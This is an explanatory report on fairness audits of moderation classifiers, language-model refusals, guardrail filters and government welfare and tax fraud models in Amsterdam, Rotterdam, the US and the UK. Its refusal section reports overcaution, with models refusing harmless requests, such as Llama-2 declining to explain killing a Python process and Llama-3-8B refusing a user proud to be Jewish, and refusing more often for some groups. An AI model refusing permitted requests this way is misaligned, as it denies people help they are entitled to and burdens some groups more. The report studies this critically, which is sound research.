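A service can raise the threshold for posts that contain a particular word without knowing anything about the author. If "gay" adds 0.24 to a harmless post's score, raising the threshold by 0.24 for posts with that word would roughly cancel the effect. However, Hartmann and colleagues found that identity terms changed the scores of hateful sentences less, because those scores were already high. The higher threshold would therefore let through some abuse that the service now catches.

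Thresholds also can't fix uninformative scores, such as those Google's service gave to texts about Jewish people. A separate threshold for a dialect would treat authors differently according to a proxy for race. None of these audits tested separate thresholds on a live platform, so the evidence for this remedy is weaker than for the others. More modestly, companies could explain how to choose a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found much guidance on this only for Perspective.

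#### Human review

The models in Tonneau and colleagues' study made poor decisions but ranked tweets well. The top-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all the hateful ones. For every 100,000 tweets, moderators would have to read 3,200 to find about 145 hateful ones, but they could leave the other 3,055 online.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewing enough English tweets to prevent 80% of engagement with hate, such as likes and replies, would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Doing this for all eight languages would have cost 7.9%. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The estimate allows for three reviewers per tweet, probably more than platforms use. But it assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review, and the study's annotators agreed only moderately about which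 tweets were hateful. The simulation also does not count harmless posts that reviewers would wrongly remove.

Reviewers can also reproduce the biases of the annotators who labelled the training data, or defer to a high score. Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect of a biased score depends on which posts a website hides before review. If it hides every post until someone reviews it, posts containing "gay" may move to the front of the queue and appear sooner than others. If it hides only posts with high scores, the same bias delays posts containing "gay".

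The simulated system put tweets with more early engagement nearer the front of the queue. This efficiently reduces the number of people who see hate, because about a tenth of hateful tweets attracted 80% of the engagement. It helps less when someone receives a hateful reply that nobody else reads, since two-thirds of hateful tweets got no early engagement and would go to the back of the queue.

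## Audits of refusals by language models

A chatbot that declines a request has in effect classified it as harmful. If harmful requests are the positive class, refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is a false positive, and complying with a harmful one is a false negative. For example, Llama-2, an early open model from Meta, refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, on the grounds that it could not help anyone harm a living being.

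Developers can train the language model itself to refuse some requests. A separate classifier, called a guardrail model, can also check the request or the answer and block whatever it labels unsafe. Some products use both methods.

Refusals fit the confusion matrix imperfectly, because a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, for instance by correcting an insulting premise. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore count an answer to a toxic prompt as an error only if the answer itself is harmful. Auditors must also decide how to count answers with warnings and replies that only ask for more details.

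### Why audits rarely test calibration

A chatbot's reply contains no score, so most audits compare error rates. Guardrail models are a partial exception because, although they usually output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", anyone who runs the model can use the probability it gave to each word as a score. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) assesses these models by their expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, averaged over bins of verdicts with similar confidence.

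A model with a low overall calibration error can still be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose a guardrail model is 90% confident in each of its verdicts on 100 prompts about each of two religions, and is right about all 100 for one religion but only 80 for the other. It is right 90% of the time overall, so its overall calibration error is zero, but it is underconfident on prompts about the first religion and overconfident on prompts about the second.

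"Calibration" also has a looser meaning in papers on refusals. When Al Hasan and Biswas write about a model's calibration strategy, they mean how readily it refuses, which is closer to the choice of a threshold.

### Harmless prompts that mention a group

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four sets of English prompts. One of these, OR-Bench, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 toxic ones. The models differed widely:

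| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one rate is almost useless for predicting the other. A model can keep both rates low, as Qwen-2.5-7B does, if it is good at distinguishing harmless prompts from harmful ones.

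However, the correlation is near zero largely because of Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38. More cautious models may therefore comply with fewer harmful requests, although a correlation of this size among so few models could be due to chance.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared refusals across 13 groups, using about 250,000 hateful and harmless texts from ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless texts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and the related model Llama-3-8B replied that it could not say anything that might seem discriminatory.

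The 16.3% is probably higher than the model's refusal rate for ordinary questions about Jewish people. Many ToxiGen texts are statements, so it is unclear what the user wants the chatbot to do. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of BOLD, a set of harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences.

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protect disabled people less well from abuse. Their figures clearly support this only for Airavata, which gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability and 2.6% to 5.7% of those about other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for Jewish people (0.59%).

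#### What the adjustment for toxic prompts measures

Al Hasan and Biswas adjust each group's refusal rate for the share of toxic prompts about it, and call the difference between the observed and adjusted rates Δ. Let r_T and r_H be the model's refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts about the group, q the toxic share of those prompts, and Q the toxic share of the whole set. Then

**Δ = (r_T − r_H) × (q − Q)**

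Δ measures how far the mix of prompts distorts a comparison. A positive Δ therefore doesn't show that a model over-protects a group, although they describe it that way. If the share of toxic prompts about a group is average, Δ is zero no matter how often the model refuses harmless prompts about that group. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless texts about Jewish people more often than those about any other group, yet its Δ for them was −0.53 percentage points, which would count as under-protection. To find over-refusal, an auditor should compare r_H directly. The 16.3% figure is already an r_H, so it needs no adjustment.

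### The same abuse aimed at different groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied failures to refuse harmful requests. They took 800 templates that ask for harmful content about an unnamed group, such as a joke that mocks its members, and inserted each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B. All the requests are abusive, so a model that protected every group equally would refuse requests about each group at the same rate.

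None of the models did so. Among the religions, each model refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists, and its refusal rates for Christians and atheists were also low. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Every model complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. Gemini and Llama complied least often for transgender men and women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

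Khorramrouz and Levy also tested combinations of identities. When one identity had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, the rate for the combination was usually close to the higher rate.

The refusal counts are fairly reliable. The researchers identified most refusals by stock phrases and had each model classify the rest of its own answers. On a sample of 500, these labels closely matched those of human annotators on which answers were refusals, but matched much less well on whether the other answers complied fully or added a disclaimer.

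Applying the stricter treatment to every group would block no legitimate request in this test, whereas equalising error rates for reported posts meant removing harmless ones. One could argue that a model should be quicker to refuse abuse of groups that already face hostility, because it does them more harm. The same template may also produce something milder about the French than about Mexicans, and Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure severity. Neither point justifies writing abuse about the other groups.

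### Guardrails and pretraining filters

Developers also filter abuse and pornography out of text before they train a model on it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four of these pretraining filters with three guardrail models: Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from academic research. They ran all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared how often sentences were flagged depending on the gender or region they mentioned.

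| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Filter: list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Filter: list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Filter: Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |

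The guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged almost nothing in any of these groups.

These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't measure how often a guardrail would block an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. The selection may also explain part of the gap, since far more of the transgender mentions in this set contained a word from the sexual list. If this difference in wording were the only cause of the gap, Llama-Guard would have to flag sentences with such words 59 percentage points more often than sentences without them, MD-Judge 53 points more often, and Qwen3Guard 87. Differences of 59 and 53 points are conceivable, but 87 is hard to believe.

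Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America or its people, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word from the list of sexual words, so many of them may come from pornographic pages. A fair comparison would use sentences that mention different groups but have similar content.

#### What the annotators would keep

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

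That would be a mistake, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where at least one system is likely to be wrong. The two students also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They were judging whether to keep a text as training data, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. Someone could want a model to learn from a text about drug use and still want a chatbot to refuse a request based on it.

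The guardrails' verdicts also differed. Agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, measured by kappa, was 0.60, but Llama-Guard's agreement with each of them was only about 0.3. On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama-Guard's unsafe verdicts were for privacy or intellectual property, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity or the way people are represented. An auditor who used one guardrail's verdicts as labels for another would therefore measure differences between company policies as well as mistakes.

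Over-filtering training data could contribute to over-refusal. A filter that removes harmless sentences about transgender people would leave a language model with too few such sentences to learn from. The same kind of shortage led Jigsaw's toxicity classifier to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so the link to over-refusal remains a hypothesis.

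### Users who state their race

The studies so far vary the group a text is about. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) varied the user instead. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentence fragments from BOLD on politics, religion, race and gender. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no personal details but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

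Qwen never refused. Gemma's results were:

| What the model could see about the user | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Stated profile, Black | 28.9% |
| Stated profile, white | 20.7% |
| Stated profile, Singaporean | 18.8% |
| No profile, African American English | 5.4% |
| No profile, Singaporean English | 0.8% |
| No profile, standard English | 4.5% |

Adding any profile had the largest effect. Even the white profile raised refusals by 16 percentage points over the plain instruction, and the Black profile raised them by another 8. The fragments were the same in every version, so they can't explain the 8-point difference, which is too large to be chance. Haq and Saldías conclude that naming an identity triggers safety training while dialect avoids it, but that is a broader conclusion than these figures support.

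It isn't clear that safety training caused the disparity. Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, 97.8% were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The other 38 were outright refusals, of which 15 went to the white profile and 7 to the Black one. Gemma may have treated the profile as the start of a conversation, with the request still to come. Even so, Black users would have had to repeat themselves more often to get the same help, which is a burden, though a smaller one than being refused outright.

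### Whose group does each study test?

The four studies differ in whose group they compare, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether models protect minorities too much or too little.

| Study | Group compared | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | The group a harmless prompt mentions | People who want to discuss the group, often its own members |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | The target of an abusive request | Members of groups the model protects less |
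| Stranisci and colleagues | The group a web sentence mentions | Readers and writers of harmless text about the group |
| Haq and Saldías | The user's own group | Users who state their race |

The first two findings could have a single cause. If a group's name makes a model more likely to classify a request as harmful, the model will refuse more requests for abuse aimed at that group and more harmless conversation about it. Requests about Jewish people have high refusal rates in both studies. The word "gay" has a similar effect on moderation scores.

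The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because the two studies used different models and prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas's results also don't fully fit it. Llama-3.1-8B, which refused harmless texts about Jewish people most often, also had one of its highest rates of harmful answers for hateful texts about them. But that rate was 0.19%, or roughly 19 answers, and the study's two automated judges differed tenfold on how many of this model's answers were harmful. A better test would give one model matched harmless and abusive requests about the same groups.

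Neither result predicts how a model treats members of the group as users, who may never mention belonging to it.

### Why dialect has a different effect in moderation

Moderation filters penalise African American English, but Gemma refused few requests written in it. That rate looks low mainly in comparison with the rate for requests that stated a profile. It differed little from the rate for the plain instruction, and chance could explain the gap between 5.4% and 4.5%. Only Singaporean English had a clearly lower rate than the plain instruction.

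A moderation filter scores the dialect text itself, often after training on labels from annotators who mistook the dialect for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in which classifiers trained on five separate Twitter data sets all rated tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard English. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, by contrast, only a one-line instruction was in dialect, and the fragment the model had to complete was in standard English. The researchers also wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so they may differ from the way people write.

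Filters that judge whole prompts can block harmless ones more often when they are written in a dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safeguards for image generators in five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard English. A test using prompts with a similar amount of misspelling suggested that the dialect itself was responsible, not just unfamiliar spelling. But another safeguard blocked fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts in African American English, and Indian English made almost no difference. Auditors therefore have to test each filter and dialect separately.

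### Do the findings apply to current systems?

Most of these models are small, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and have had several successors. The studies' results also give reasons not to generalise. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, while Llama-3.3-70B, a larger and later relative, refused 2.0%. *Position* (2026) compared one model's answers across four demographic groups, with 800 answers for each, and found a gap in refusals of one answer in 800. The gap in the share of answers containing stereotyped words was larger, at five percentage points.

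Models that read images vary just as much in how often they refuse. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models neutral questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Depending on the group, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49% to 65% of the questions and Qwen2-VL refused 35% to 51%. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% for any group. One of those four linked skin tone to personal qualities, so fewer refusals did not always mean better answers.

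Some evidence about how models treat different users comes from models that were at the frontier when researchers tested them. Haq and Saldías cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who added short user biographies to factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B withheld information more often when the biography suggested that the user had less education, spoke weaker English or came from outside the United States.

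Recent models refuse far fewer harmless requests than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. However, Fable 5.1 also runs behind separate classifiers that block some harmless requests, particularly about computer security, and a test of the model alone would miss those refusals.

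Developers also publish some comparisons between kinds of request. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes a test of whether a model refuses either request in 1,350 pairs that ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, refused one of 300 legitimate requests about elections (0.33%). These tests cover political viewpoints and elections, but not race, religion or the user's language.

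A low overall refusal rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a model refuses 0.5% of all harmless requests, and 2% of those requests mention a particular religion. The model could refuse 10% of the requests that mention the religion and only 0.3% of the rest. To rule this out, developers would need to publish refusal rates by group and by language, measured on the whole product, including any separate classifiers.

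## Audits of fraud detection

Fraud models usually predict officials' decisions rather than fraud itself, because developers train them on what officials decided in earlier cases. An official may have marked a case because of a lie, a misread form or a missing document. Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications in 2023, predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model to detect fraud in requests for advance payments, and counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refuses the payment. A false positive in these systems is someone whom an official cleared, and a true positive may be someone who made an innocent mistake.

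### What an investigation costs

A flag in Amsterdam exposed applicants to investigators who can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and visit homes unannounced. The flag did not itself reject an application, but payments may stop until the investigators finish. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

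The harm can be far greater when officials treat an algorithm's flag as proof. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

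A review that finds an error can still do harm out of proportion to it. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes the DWP's repeated reviews, starting in August 2024, of a 64-year-old woman's claim for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. Her doctor warned the department that she was a suicide risk. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, although a complaints body found that the DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. The department began its latest review in November 2026, sooner than its own rules allow. It isn't known whether a model selected her claim. If one had, the first review would count as a true positive, so an audit of false positives would have missed the harm it did her.

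### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

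The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could stand in for ethnicity. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates each feature's contribution to the score and adds them up. Officials could therefore see how much an applicant's assets had raised the score, but not whether assets were predictive partly because they differed by nationality.

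The labels used to train Amsterdam's welfare fraud model were a bigger weakness than the model itself. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. The training data also covered only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries.

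#### One model, several verdicts

Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that the city ran, returning only totals. The table shows the results for the original model. Its last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
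| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the measures in the first three rows, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, which it called the false positive share. It reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, and that this burden should fall equally on all groups. It rejected the measure in the fourth row because it considered the efficiency of the model's predictions too narrow a criterion.

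The false positive share looks like the false positive rate but divides by everyone in the group instead of only those with nothing to find:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

A group with a higher recorded base rate therefore has a lower false positive share at the same false positive rate. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, but they were 70% more likely when counting only applicants whose papers were in order. If the city had brought both groups' shares to 14% in these data, the false positive rates would still have been 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

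The city's measure is easier to calculate in practice, because an auditor needs the outcomes of the flagged cases and the size of each group, but not the truth about people the model didn't flag. The two measures give nearly the same results when few applications deserve investigation, because 1 minus the base rate is then close to 1 in every group. They diverge in test data like these, where about half the cases are positive.

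#### The correction

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not a feature, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

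The city responded by reweighting the training data. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. In the next test, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost the same.

Other gaps widened, including the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The base rates in the table explain why. If both groups had a false positive rate of 26% and a false negative rate of 50%, 37% of the flags against Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 26% of those against non-Dutch applicants. The gap would be 11 percentage points, up from the original 6.

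When base rates differ, the theorems rule out equality on every measure, but a model with better information can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another in such cases. Reweighting, however, gave Smart Check no new information.

The original model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting by nationality increased the difference. The city told the reporters that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned it about this type of problem. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

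#### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The disparities reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to uncover a problem.

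The excess of flags has a likely explanation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than in real life. Suppose half the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and cases of each kind otherwise looked alike. The odds at the model's threshold of 0.56 would then shrink to

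(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096,

so an applicant who just reached the threshold would have a 9% chance of deserving investigation instead of 56%. The city could have raised the threshold.

Nobody has explained the reversal. The applicants may have changed since 2022, or the investigators may have judged them differently. Chance may also explain part of it. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. A pilot of this size could detect a doubling of the error rate, like the one in the first test, but might not distinguish a 22% increase from no difference.

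Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted another 12 months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from consulting firm Deloitte.

#### Were the caseworkers any better?

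Unusually, Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. After reweighting, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate. The city could not check this directly in the pilot because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so it could only compare the model with their earlier results.

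The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still says the model selects applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. Those claims come from the tests, and the entry doesn't mention the pilot that contradicted them.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and the city took few of Amsterdam's precautions. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that the model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and that it targeted single mothers with a migrant background.

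Fluency in Dutch is an obvious proxy for ethnicity. It could also predict errors in its own right, because people who struggle with the language may misread a form. The label is therefore especially important. If it includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, a model can predict the label accurately and still flag people for investigation who made mistakes because they needed help with the language.

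Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Comparing flag rates by language fluency would have taken little effort, because the model already used that information. The comparison could not have shown whether the difference was justified, but the city would have had to give a reason for it. France's social security agency also confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

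### US tax audits

In the best-known study of race in tax enforcement, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith, Goldin and colleagues examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits.

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, an extension of the surname method that regulators of US lenders have used. They then calculated the disparity in audit rates in two ways. The first weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black, which mixes the groups and so tends to understate the gap. The second fits a line relating audits to that probability. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those whose names and neighbourhoods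 suggest that they are Black are audited more. The researchers used records that included race to check that the errors ran in these directions. The true figure should therefore lie between the two estimates, which are that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. Black claimants had a higher audit rate than other claimants, so the gap didn't arise only because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often.

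Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit, and found that the result depended on what the model predicted. Suppose 80% of one set of returns understate the tax due by $500 each, and 30% of another set understate it by $5,000 each. Audits would recover an average of $400 per return from the first set and $1,500 from the second. The first set would be audited if the model predicted whether a return contains any underreporting, and the second if it predicted the amount.

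With real tax returns, choosing audits to recover the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Minimising the share of audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates, as did focusing on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. A yes-or-no target, which records only whether someone underpaid, spares people pointless audits but treats a small mistake the same as a large evasion. Smart Check also had a yes-or-no target, and nobody has tested whether predicting the size of an overpayment would have changed whom it flagged.

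Audits that recover more money may take longer, because complicated returns need skilled staff. An agency that counts completed audits has an incentive to choose simple ones. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told senators that the agency's own initial findings also suggested that it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates.

### The UK's benefit models

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first payment. A machine-learning model scores the requests, and a member of staff approves or refuses those with high scores. The model scored around a million people in one year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

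The DWP did not at first volunteer its fairness findings. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

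The DWP published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares each group with a larger one on two measures. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
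| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

#### A confusing test of fairness

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) considers a result good if both ratios move in the same direction. The results for couples and for people reporting an illness meet this test because both ratios are below 1. The results for non-UK nationals and for claimants over 44 do not, and the department promised to retrain the model.

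This test corresponds to none of the standard criteria and can give perverse answers. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from single UK nationals, and staff refuse 40 of them. Applying the published ratios gives these results:

| | Referred per 1,000 | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Couples | 83 | 8 | 75 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 88 | 139 |

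Even in one of the department's good results, couples would be less likely than single claimants to face a check but more likely to face an unnecessary one. A referral would also be much weaker evidence of fraud for a couple.

Whether the model is fair to non-UK nationals depends on the criterion. Its precision is almost equal for UK and non-UK nationals, as one would expect from a sound model if fraud were more common among requests in non-UK nationals' names. The DWP notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so these requests may not come from real non-UK nationals. But the model fails badly by Amsterdam's criterion, because it wrongly refers non-UK nationals 2.3 times as often as UK nationals. Those wrongly referred are genuine claimants, even if people posing as non-UK nationals commit the fraud.

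#### What the assessment leaves out

The DWP measured only one protected attribute, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's optional questions about race, sex and other characteristics. Nationality and reported illness are related to race and disability, but the department warns against using them as substitutes.

The label is also flawed, because if a member of staff wrongly refuses a genuine request, the assessment counts the referral as correct. The department says that a referral delays payment by only a day, but that is the median for requests that staff approved, so it excludes people who should have had an advance but never got one.

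The DWP does protect the label from one source of bias. Its staff receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk requests without seeing the scores, so a high score can't influence their decision. Foxglove, a campaign group that took up the issue, accepts this account in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* and concludes that the model does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. The model still affects who faces a review, and caseworkers can refuse only the requests that reach them.

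The random checks show that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as choosing requests at random. They could also show how much fraud it misses in each group, which would allow a comparison of false negative rates, but the assessment reports only the overall figure.

In a letter to MPs, the DWP said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. The department pays out £0.8 billion in advances a year. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model's savings are a small part of the fall in advances fraud, which the department attributes to a wider set of controls. Such small savings make a disparity produced by the model harder to justify.

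#### The live test on Universal Credit reviews

The department is now testing AI on a larger programme, the Targeted Case Review, which checks whether someone is receiving the right amount of Universal Credit. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through a review in the coming years. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the DWP was testing a model to help choose which claims to review. The department says that staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

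In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The department answered that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That can be true even if a model selects claims for review, since a review is not formally a fraud investigation and a person may decide whether to act on the model's output. The distinction matters less to claimants who have to prove their circumstances again.

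The results for advances are weak evidence about the new model, because the decision and the label are different. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find that a claimant has been overpaid, has been underpaid or has committed fraud. If the label combines all three, some true positives will be people whom the department owes money. An audit would need to separate the three outcomes. It would also need to compare the cases the model selects with a random sample of reviews, because otherwise the department will learn only about claims the model already flags.

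### Should governments abandon these models?

#### The case for testing and repair

De Koning did not think the pilot's results were necessarily a reason to scrap Smart Check. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI quoted by the Pulitzer Center, thinks that finding a fair system will take trial and error, and that mistakes are part of that process. The DWP similarly considers it reasonable to keep the Advances model while retraining it. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks government systems, is stricter and would allow the profiling of welfare recipients only under tightly defined conditions and without the use of protected characteristics.

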